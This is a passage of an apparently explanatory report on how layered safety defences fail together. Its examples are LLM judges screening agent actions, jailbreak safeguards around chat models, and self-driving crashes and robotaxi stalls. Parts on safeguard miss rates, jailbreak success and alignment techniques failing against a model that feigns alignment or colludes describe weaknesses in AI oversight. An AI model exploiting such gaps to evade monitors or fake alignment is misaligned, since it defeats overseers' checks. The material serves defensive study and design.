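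However, a layer that works differently still has to be effective. In examples from cloud identity, software build systems and similar areas that the rules were not written for, the rule list missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions, compared with about 6% elsewhere. Even if its misses are independent of its partner's, a layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what its partner misses. On a collection of risky code from another research team, every layer missed most cases, and the misses of the paired rules and judge were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

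Several results also depended on how Yang counted the verdict "review", which passes an action to a person. There were no human reviewers in the test, so Yang counted reviews first as catches and then as misses, and five conclusions changed. All five had looked better for the judge that used the verdict most, OpenAI's, which chose it for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions:

- Its miss rate was 1.4% if reviews counted as catches and 9.8% if they did not, so the best judge became an ordinary one.
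- Its misses seemed less correlated with the other judges' misses than they were on the stricter count.
- As a fourth judge, it seemed to add 21 catches, but 8 of them were reviews.
- The apparent advantage of mixing companies shrank by half.
- Pairs of rules and judge beat pairs of judges convincingly in only 6 of 12 comparisons when reviews counted as catches, but in all 12 when they did not.

Counting reviews as catches makes sense only if people have time to look at what the layer sends them.

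The good result for rules and judges is also less certain than it looks, and Yang writes that "independence was not established". Their correlation was close to zero, but they missed so few actions together that the true value could be quite different. Yang had set a limit on how much association would still count as independence, and none of the four pairs of rules and judge met it. All four met a looser limit, but so did two judges that plainly failed together, so meeting it doesn't show independence.

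The miss rates were unstable. Yang collected the verdicts again, using an earlier version of one judge and delivering the tasks differently. That judge's misses fell from 95 to 21, while its false alarms rose from 4 to 76 out of 379 harmless actions. The overlap between judges barely changed. These results support Yang's advice to choose layers that work in different ways and then measure them together. They also suggest repeating the measurement when a provider updates a model.

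### Seven safeguards around a chat model

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards together around a chat model: two filters on the prompt's wording, a guard model that classifies prompts and answers, two probes that read the chat model's internal activity, an added instruction that encourages refusals, and a method that varies the prompt and takes the majority response. They tried to obtain answers to 100 harmful requests. The chat models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2, date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so the exact rates are a poor guide to today's products, and the way the safeguards combined is more informative.

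Leaving out the guard model, which blocked almost everything, the pairs of safeguards had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 on Vicuna. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same test repeatedly with no safeguard, the requests that succeeded in one run correlated at 0.62 with those that succeeded in another. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered with or without a safeguard, so the correlations between safeguards don't by themselves show that they share a blind spot.

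This is Eckhardt and Lee's effect, and Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated its size. Allowing for the difficulty of each request removed 71% of the average correlation on Vicuna, or 83% by a second method, but only 34% on Llama-2. For the judges of agent actions, Yang's estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how the calculation measured difficulty and counted reviews. Uneven difficulty therefore matters a great deal, but nobody has a general figure for its effect yet. Replacing a shared part can fix failures that have a common cause, but failures on hard cases call for a layer for which different cases are hard.

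The guard model provided nearly all the protection of the full set. On Vicuna, 3% of attempts got past the guard model alone and 2% got past all seven safeguards. Without the guard model, 57% got past the other six, compared with 65% for the best of those six alone. Based on their separate results, the expected figure for the six together was 47%. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs, and none did better than its stronger member alone. In one comparison, two of the seven safeguards left the model's answer unchanged on all 800 prompts, so they could not have helped. The share of attempts that got past the guard model rose from 3% to 19% when a different method produced the prompts.

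### False alarms accumulate

As with the train door's detectors, any single layer can stop a harmless case. If n independent layers each raise false alarms on a share f of harmless cases, together they stop a share 1 − (1−f)ⁿ of those cases. Three layers at 2% each stop 5.9% of harmless cases, and ten stop 18.3%. Overlap helps here, because if all three layers raise false alarms on the same cases, the total stays at 2%.

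Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous. Each layer misses 10% of dangerous actions and stops 2% of harmless ones, and the layers are independent.

| Layer added | Extra dangerous actions caught | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 2,000 | 220 |
| Second | 0.9 | 1,960 | 2,200 |
| Third | 0.09 | 1,920 | 21,000 |

Each further layer adds almost as many false alarms as the one before but catches only a tenth as many harmful actions. Whether a third layer is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents. It is clearly worthwhile if catching an action saves a life and a false alarm delays a command by a second. If it prevents only mistaken edits that someone could undo from a backup, it probably is not. The calculation holds only if people handle the ten-thousandth alarm as carefully as the first.

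Real safeguards can do worse than this formula predicts. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their seven safeguards on 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. Vicuna refused 8% of these without any safeguards. When they tested each safeguard alone, 60% of the requests led to a refusal with at least one of them. If the refusals had been independent, that figure would have been 81%, so the overlap should have kept the combined refusal rate well below that. But all seven together refused 83%, including 23 requests that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change what the chat model receives, and together they produced refusals that neither caused alone. The full set also refused 398 of 400 other harmless requests that sound risky.

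The 2% false alarm rate in such calculations is also hard to estimate, because a false alarm rate holds only for the kind of traffic it was measured on. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one probe to stop about 1% of ordinary instructions, but it stopped 26% of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

### A checker simple enough to be perfect

Engineers can multiply probabilities for one kind of pair without showing that the two components fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex component A, which certainly has faults, and a checker B, which is so simple and thoroughly analysed that it may have none. Either component can bring the system to a safe state.

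The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails on a case only if A and B both fail on it.
2. B can fail only if it contains a fault.
3. So the probability of a system failure is at most the probability that A fails multiplied by the probability that B is not perfect.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, multiply the probability that layer A fails by the probability that layer B has a fault, and describe the product as a conservative bound on the probability that both fail. Suppose A fails in 1 case in 1,000 and engineers have good grounds to be 99% confident that B is free of faults. The system then fails in at most 1 case in 100,000, even if a faulty B would fail every time A does.

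The calculation still holds for hard cases, because whether B is perfect does not depend on which case arrives. A difficult case makes A more likely to fail, but a perfect B handles it anyway. A 1% chance that B is imperfect is therefore much safer than a 1% miss rate. If B were an ordinary checker that missed 1% of cases, with a correlation of 0.1 between its misses and A's failures, the system's failure rate would be about 32 times the bound.

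Bloomfield and Rushby apply this argument only to guards that use no AI or machine learning to perceive their surroundings or decide what to do. A guard that relies on the AI system's perception of the road does not qualify, because it would miss any pedestrian the AI system missed. The guard must also be able to bring the system to a safe state. Stopping works for a train but not for an aircraft in flight. The two probabilities are also estimates, and one mistaken assumption about how the system will be used could make both too low.

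Finally, Littlewood and Rushby call a checker "perfect" if it always does what its specification requires. Such a checker can still miss a hazard that nobody wrote into the specification. The doors at Ealing Broadway, for example, met the European standard for detecting obstacles and still closed on a passenger's hand.

Where the requirements hold, the checker can be an ordinary system. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a block of airspace. A conventional navigation system tracks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the AI steers it towards the boundary. In other cases, the designer can change the task so that a simple checker is enough. For example, a driverless shuttle bus needs machine learning to recognise pedestrians on a public road, but it doesn't have to recognise them if it runs on its own isolated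 track.

A layer that adds little to guaranteed safety can still be worth having. For example, a second guard can prevent a self-driving car from constantly making emergency stops. In nuclear power stations, the safety claim depends only on the shutdown system, but a limitation system usually returns the reactor to its normal operating range when it drifts, which makes disruptive and expensive shutdowns less frequent.

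### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

No checker of this kind exists for most of what a general-purpose model does, so developers also rely on alignment techniques, which train or adjust a model so that it does not cause harm. Here too, developers hope that one technique will work where another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Their analysis, which they call exploratory, relies on argument and includes no experiments.

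The three techniques that are cheapest to use turned out to have nearly the same weaknesses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A variant uses ratings from another AI system that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai judge that all three could fail under any of these conditions:

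- The model's abilities become extreme or increase suddenly.
- The model learns early in its development to pretend to be aligned.
- Later training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in unrelated areas.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- The model behaves well in training and dangerously in new situations.

The two techniques that involve several AI systems could also fail if those systems colluded. A developer who uses all three techniques therefore has much less protection than three independent ones would provide.

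Dung and Mai find debate and representation engineering a more promising pair. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which could expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjusts them. Representation engineering is vulnerable to early pretence but avoids four of debate's five weaknesses. The fifth, dangerous behaviour in new situations, affects all seven techniques except Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a reason not to build it.

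A table of shared weaknesses cannot show how strongly the failures of two techniques are correlated. Both might be vulnerable to a sudden jump in ability but fail at different points, so the overlap could be smaller than the table suggests. It could also be larger, since the list of seven conditions is incomplete. The comparison is most useful for choosing which combinations to test. Debate with representation engineering is an obvious candidate, but Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general-purpose model trained with debate.

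## How do mechanisms undermine one another in operation?

The calculations for layers use a fixed miss rate for each layer, regardless of what else the system contains. In operation, however, mechanisms affect how well others work. Engineers switch one off because it interferes with another, or a person pays less attention because a machine is also monitoring. Such interference is hard to see in a design document because the combination can hurt someone even when every part works as its designers intended.

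### An emergency brake that was off

Uber's self-driving test car, a Volvo, had three protections against hitting a pedestrian: Volvo's emergency brake, emergency braking in Uber's software, and an operator in the driver's seat. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, all three failed to stop the car from killing a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Volvo's brake was off, Uber's software was holding back its own braking, and the operator was looking down towards a phone.

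The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label switches back and forth between "vehicle" and "other" |
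| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle", with a predicted path outside the car's lane |
| 1.5 | The label returns to "other", now partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The label is "bicycle" again, fully in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends, an alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
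| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

The software could not work out where the woman was going because it discarded an object's past positions every time it changed the object's label. It also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², or for braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real, which also gave the operator time to take over. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. But the operator got no signal when the second began. When the second ended, the permitted braking still could not prevent the collision, and Uber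 had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

The lost second probably made little difference, since a rough calculation from Uber's two limits suggests that immediate braking would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35. Volvo's braking system could have made a much bigger difference. Volvo simulated the crash with that system on, varying the woman's walking speed and angle across 20 runs. The car missed her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

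Those results come from the manufacturer and assume perfect sensors. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could deal with pedestrians. However, when the British testing centre Thatcham Research recreated the conditions on a closed course with a motorised dummy, a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

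Volvo's braking system was off because it clashed with Uber's system in two ways. Both systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one. Turning Volvo's system off whenever Uber's software was driving removed both problems, but Uber's replacement was weaker in some respects.

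After the crash, Uber solved both problems by moving its radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system should have priority in which circumstances. It then left Volvo's automatic braking enabled. Uber also dropped the one-second suppression and reported no rise in false alarms, though by then it had lowered its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25.

### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

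The car in Tempe did too little, but a Cruise robotaxi in a San Francisco accident did further harm after it had stopped. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the San Francisco accident as a hard case.

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. The robotaxi came to rest 1.78 seconds after hitting her. About a twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

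Pulling over was one of the car's fallbacks. Such a fallback is meant to bring the car to what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, objects that the name is an overstatement, because it refers only to a stable stop that should make a crash less likely. The definition does not require the stop, or the manoeuvre leading to it, to be the least risky option available.

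Cruise's cars could respond to a collision by making an emergency stop or by moving to the outermost lane and stopping there, which keeps the road clear. The right choice depended on what had just happened. Cruise (2024) commissioned and released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to Exponent, the software wrongly concluded that the collision was at the car's side, which triggered the move to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane and should have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge.

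Exponent found no hardware or software faults in the usual sense. The fallback did what Cruise had designed it to do after a side collision. But it depended on a correct diagnosis when one was especially hard to make. The woman was so close that the car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of her. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them.

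The fallback also made remote assistance useless. Cruise's remote staff could look through the car's cameras and give it instructions. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them, and that no car should move after a collision until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who might be underneath.

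Koopman suspects that public pressure contributed to the design. Robotaxis had repeatedly blocked traffic in San Francisco, and a line of stalled Cruise cars had blocked streets in one neighbourhood that August. A company criticised for this has a reason to get its cars out of the way quickly. This is plausible but unproven, since the investigation did not cover Cruise's safety engineering.

The dragging could have continued for up to 100 feet. It ended because the woman's body held the car back and one wheel spun. A check that compares wheel speeds detected the difference and stopped the car, even though the software never recognised that anyone was under it.

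### Hundreds of cars waiting for the same people

Waiting for a person is safer after a collision, but it creates a different hazard when many cars do it together. This happened with Waymo's robotaxis on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a San Francisco substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city, and some of the cars stopped in the middle of intersections.

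Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote employee and waits for the answer before going. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day during a large power outage, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

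Waymo (2026) reported to California's utilities commission that the first signals failed around noon and that its cars then had no notable trouble for hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help. Waymo notes that this total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

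Simple queueing arithmetic shows how a fleet can cope for hours and then come to a standstill. In this invented example, 30 remote assistants each take half a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 60 a minute. On a normal day, 800 cars each send a request after every 20 minutes of driving, which makes 40 a minute, and the assistants respond promptly. An increase to 50 a minute would hardly slow the answers.

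Now suppose that dark signals make each car send a request three times as often, after every 6 minutes and 40 seconds of driving. The assistants would need to answer 120 requests a minute, twice as many as they can, so a queue forms. It grows until the cars still driving send only 60 requests a minute. By then, half the fleet is standing still, and each car waits nearly seven minutes for an answer.

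Tests of a single car would not reveal this problem, because one car gets its answer in half a minute. The outage was an unusual common cause because it made too many cars need remote assistance at once, rather than breaking the remote assistance itself.

Bryant Walker Smith, an autonomous vehicle researcher, noted in a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that some of the waiting robotaxis were also blocking others. Clearing the jam could then require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car without considering the others.

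Waymo responded by adding an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It also created a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes deal with power cuts, but other events can also strand a fleet.

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in San Francisco's Presidio district after a fireworks show, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Many people there reported losing mobile service. Koopman told the station that a car without a connection cannot get help, and that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that some of the cars ran out of charge while idling and blocked traffic for hours.

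Waymo blamed extreme congestion for the disruption. It is unclear how many of the cars were waiting for help and how many were just stuck in traffic. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that the city's mayor had raised the matter with the state. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars got stuck again in November, this time on flooded streets, and that Waymo paused its San Francisco service.

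Stopping when in doubt usually protects a car's passengers and the people around it, and according to Waymo's data, its cars are much less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. But a stopped car can also do harm. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), which summarises a CNN investigation, reports that city leaders in Austin said Waymo cars had obstructed the response to a mass shooting. Hazards like this belong in a fault tree for the whole fleet, which a team that analyses one car at a time is unlikely to draw.

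### Doctors who go back to working without AI

A backlog weakens human review by using up people's time. An automated check may also weaken it by taking away their practice.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the live video. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues examined how well doctors perform without AI once their hospital has started using it. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes their results.

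The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. It compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced AI with those performed without it in the three months after.

| Colonoscopies without AI | Number | With at least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI was available | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI became routine | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

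The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients instead of 145. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before the centres introduced AI.

A loss of skill could explain this, but the study was observational and did not assign patients to the two periods at random. The review also lists trends over time, seasonal variation and differences between the patients as possible explanations. For example, if the centres used AI mainly for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find, and the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors' skill had not changed. Two three-month periods in one country are also limited evidence of whether such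 a decline would continue, level off or reverse.

The review found no other direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skills this way, and treats the result as an early signal. A prospective trial, which follows doctors according to a plan made in advance, can rule out more of the alternative explanations. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with doctors of different levels of experience.

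If the loss is real, its importance depends on how often doctors still work without AI. Suppose a hospital uses AI for 90% of its colonoscopies and detection in the other 10% drops to 22.4%. The hospital matches its old overall rate if doctors with AI find adenomas in 29.1% of patients, barely more than they used to find alone. If the hospital uses AI for only half of its colonoscopies, doctors with AI have to find adenomas in 34.4% of patients.

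The loss would matter most when the AI system fails, because the fallback is then a doctor working alone, and the designers may have estimated that doctor's performance from data collected before the AI arrived. Multiplying miss rates has the same problem. If a hospital measures its doctors' miss rate, installs an AI system and then multiplies the two rates, its figure for the doctors may be out of date.

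### People who rely on the other protections

People can also stop using skills they still have. Uber's operator in Tempe knew how to take over the car and had travelled the same route in self-driving mode 73 times. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the car hit a woman. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least hit her at a lower speed.

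The investigators describe this kind of distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less closely when it seldom needs intervention. The distraction also undermined the car's other protections, because Uber had relied on the operator to make up for their limits. Uber let the software suppress its braking for a second because it expected the operator to be ready to brake, and it expected the same operator to compensate for the absence of Volvo's automatic braking.

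Uber had also relaxed its supervision of the test cars. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet for recording events. Because the tablet made recording easier, Uber removed the second person and gave both jobs to one operator, which allowed it to put more cars on the road.

The political scientist Scott Sagan described such effects more generally in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure in three ways:

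- **Common-mode error:** An addition can disable the protections that were already there. For example, every new guard is another person who might be helping the attackers.
- **Social shirking:** Each guard makes less effort because there are others to do the job.
- **Overcompensation:** An organisation that feels better protected takes more risks.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agreed that guards affect each other's performance and are not independent backups. As Sagan acknowledged, this does not show that extra guards are useless. Whether they help depends on how strong the effects are, which Bunn demonstrated by changing one assumption in Sagan's example of shirking.

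In that example, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard reduces it by either 15% or 5% of its current value. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, if their successes are otherwise independent.

| Guards | Each loses 15 points per addition | Each loses 15% per addition | Each loses 5% per addition |
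|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, two guards are the best number and six are worthless. With a 15% loss, a third guard still helps a little, and further additions hardly matter at this scale. With a 5% loss, every addition helps. Bunn considers a percentage loss more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and the people who run them evidently don't believe that guards become useless after the first five. This is fairly weak evidence, since Sagan argues that organisations under pressure add guards without knowing whether it helps.

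Bunn's other arguments are stronger. Extra guards can make each guard more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. A larger force also makes it easier to have two people present for every critical task, so that a traitor is never alone. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a serious problem, but one among 20 should make little difference.

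Yet Bunn also found drawbacks that Sagan had not mentioned. A site that adds guards in a hurry may make the existing ones work longer hours, check new recruits less carefully or hold down pay. Some evidence suggested that all of this was happening at American nuclear plants after 2001. An AI company that has to hire many human reviewers quickly could run into the same problems.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a simulation of a simple security system that keeps adding guards. Common-mode errors made the system backfire. Shirking made it inefficient and worsened the effect of common-mode errors. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself, but it left the system in a state where a common-mode error easily could. Like Bunn's curves, the results depend on assumptions about how people behave, so they cannot establish how much people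 actually shirk.

Bunn proposed measuring these effects in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already carry out. But guards know when a test is taking place, which probably reduces shirking. Recordings of ordinary shifts avoid that problem, and Uber had such recordings from a camera facing the operator in each test car. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones. However, it checked the videos infrequently, usually after somebody had reported a possible violation. Nobody had reported the operator in the Tempe crash, and investigators found no evidence that Uber had ever reviewed her recordings.

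## Do defences built into the same model conflict?

Uber could turn off Volvo's brake without changing its own software, and the two companies later agreed which system should have priority. Defences inside a model are harder to separate. These protections change the model's training data, its training or its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Because they act on the same weights, adding a second defence can undo the first. Filters around a model may miss the same cases, but adding one normally doesn't stop another from working.

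Much of the research concerns four defences:

- Adversarial training shows the model inputs with small changes designed to cause mistakes, so that it learns to handle them.
- Differential privacy limits how much any single training record can influence the model, usually by adding noise during training.
- Watermarking teaches the model an odd response to specially marked inputs, so that its owner can recognise a stolen copy.
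- Fairness constraints penalise the model during training if its results differ between groups, such as men and women.

Watermarking can conflict with defences against backdoors, which are hidden rules that tie a trigger to a fixed answer. Attackers plant backdoors by slipping doctored examples into the training data, so developers have defences that remove them. Many watermarks are backdoors planted by the model's owner, and these defences remove them too. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, watermarked a model that sorts pictures of clothing by adding a white patch to a tenth of its training pictures. The model then gave the watermark response to 99.9% of marked test pictures. After further training on clean pictures, a standard remedy for backdoors, it did so for only 10.2%, about the same as a model that was never watermarked.

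### Overfitting and memorisation

Other interactions are less obvious. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed earlier experiments and conjectured that two properties of trained models explain most of them. One is overfitting, the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data. The other is memorisation, which concerns a single training record:

memorisation = P(correct answer after training with the record) − P(correct answer after training without it).

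If a model labels a picture of an unusual garment correctly 95% of the time when trained on that picture and 40% of the time when trained without it, the score is 0.55. A model can memorise a few odd records like this and still do equally well on new data.

Defences and attacks can increase, reduce or depend on properties of a model such as memorisation. A watermark works only if the model memorises the marked examples, but differential privacy reduces memorisation, so the two defences tend to conflict.

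Adversarial training has a less expected side effect, because it makes the training data less private. In a membership inference attack, someone works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which matters if the data came from a clinic or a dating app. Duddu and colleagues explain the connection roughly as follows:

1. For each training record, adversarial training looks for the small change that causes the largest error, then adjusts the model to get the changed version right.
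2. The model memorises these changed versions by bending its decision boundary, the dividing line between one answer and another, around them.
3. Some training records now have more influence on the model, so its outputs for training records differ more from its outputs for new ones.
4. Membership inference relies on that difference, so the attack succeeds more often.

More training data weakens this effect, and a larger model strengthens it.

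The survey found similar side effects for other defences. The table shows how three of them usually affect three risks.

| Defence | Altered inputs fool the model | Attackers learn who was in the data | The model treats groups unequally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Less | More | More |
| Differential privacy | More | Less | More |
| Fairness constraints | More | More | Less |

Each defence reduces the risk it targets but tends to increase the other two. For example, fairness constraints can make a model memorise some records from minority groups, which exposes the people in those records to membership inference. There are exceptions, such as differential privacy, which with some settings also makes a model harder to fool.

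The framework is better at explaining such effects than at predicting them. It lists factors, such as the size of the dataset or the model, that go up or down with each defence and each risk. If a defence and a risk both rise with the same factor, the framework predicts that the defence increases the risk. But the factors can give conflicting predictions. Six factors connect adversarial training with membership inference, and four of them predict less leakage. To get the right answer, a user must already know that the difference in outputs matters most.

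Duddu and colleagues tested two new predictions on census records, and both held. One was that a fairness constraint would make it harder to reconstruct people's records from the model's outputs. The reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95 when the model used 10 facts about each person, but did not clearly change with 20 or 30. Two successes are modest support, especially since the team chose these cases partly because it already had the code.

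### Four questions about two defences

A developer who has chosen two defences needs to know whether both will still work when combined. A simple rule, which Duddu and colleagues call the naive technique, allows this only if the two act at different stages. Some defences change the data before training, some change the training itself, and others change the finished model or its inputs and outputs.

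Their own procedure from 2024, Def\Con, also looks at what each defence does. It takes two defences in the order in which the developer applies them:

1. Do both act at the same stage? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
2. Does the later defence change the whole model or every training record? If so, it will probably overwrite the earlier one, and the two conflict. If it changes only some records or outputs, or nothing at all, they are compatible.
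3. Does the earlier defence depend on a weakness in the model, as a watermark depends on a backdoor? If not, the two are compatible.
4. Does the later defence remove that weakness, on purpose or as a side effect? If so, they conflict. If not, they are compatible.

For the watermark and the further training on clean pictures, the answer to question 1 is no and the answers to questions 3 and 4 are yes, so Def\Con correctly predicts a conflict. It also permits some pairs that the naive rule forbids. For example, a developer can put one watermark in the data to reveal unauthorised use of the dataset and another to reveal theft of the model. Both act before training, but each marks only some of the pictures. In the tests, both remained detectable essentially every time.

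The reasoning behind question 4 also applies to some mechanisms outside the model, since training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less informative.

### Three missed conflicts

Most of the tested pairs were compatible, so Def\Con's accuracy should be measured in a way that counts conflicts separately. Balanced accuracy does this by averaging the share of compatible pairs that a rule recognises and the share of conflicts that it recognises.

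| Pairs tested | Rule | Compatible pairs recognised | Conflicts recognised | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 from earlier research | Def\Con | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 90% |
| 8 from earlier research | Naive | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 40% |
| 30 new ones | Def\Con | 22 of 22 | 5 of 8 | 81% |
| 30 new ones | Naive | 16 of 22 | 0 of 8 | 36% |

The naive rule missed every conflict. Calling every pair compatible would have scored 50%, so the naive rule is easy to beat. (The paper's text gives the naive rule 18 correct answers on the new pairs, but its breakdown gives 16.) The 30 new pairs are the better test of Def\Con because Duddu and colleagues had used the earlier research to refine the procedure.

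The most important result for safety is that Def\Con missed three conflicts among the new pairs. It approved 25 pairs, so about one in eight of its approvals was wrong. Different settings fixed one of the three, which raised the balanced accuracy to 86%, but no setting that the team tried fixed the other two.

One of them combined adversarial training with pruning, which deletes weights that seem to carry a backdoor. The clothing model classified 76.6% of attacked pictures correctly with adversarial training alone, but 46% after pruning. For a model that estimated people's age from their faces, the figure fell from 37.4% to zero. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the weights storing backdoors overlap with those that adversarial training relies on.

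Pruning changes the whole model, but Def\Con checks for such changes only when both defences act at the same stage. Checking for them every time would have caught this conflict, but it would also have ruled out pruning after a fairness constraint, a combination that worked in the same tests.

The other failure involved a fairness constraint and fingerprinting, which identifies stolen copies without changing the model. The fingerprint depended on the position of the model's decision boundary, which the constraint had probably moved. Def\Con includes no question about whether two defences depend on the same boundary.

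The tests also left out the ten pairs in which both defences act during training, including any two of adversarial training, differential privacy and fairness constraints. Def\Con predicts a conflict for all ten. Researchers have combined some of these pairs by writing a single training objective for both defences, for example by giving minority groups more weight in adversarial training. But this takes expertise and often lowers accuracy or weakens one of the defences. Duddu and colleagues also cite theoretical results that no classifier can be private, fair and highly accurate at once.

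### Sets of three

For larger sets, Def\Con checks the defences in pairs. If several act at the same stage, it looks for an order in which none overwrites the one before. It then checks that group against the defences at the other stages, and a single conflicting pair rules out the whole set.

Testing defences in pairs can miss conflicts that only appear when three are present. Suppose a watermark counts as proof of ownership if the model responds to at least half of the marked inputs, and two later defences each cut the response rate by 30%. Either one alone lowers the rate from 100% to 70%, so both pairs pass. Together they lower it to 49%, which is too low to prove ownership.

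Duddu and colleagues tested a few sets of three defences, all built from pairs that had worked, and concluded that the sets worked too. But the result for one set looks like a conflict between all three defences. That set combined adversarial training of the clothing model with a watermark in its outputs and explanations of which parts of a picture influenced each answer. The error in the explanations was 0.12 without the other defences, 0.22 with adversarial training, 0.11 with the watermark and 0.96 with both.

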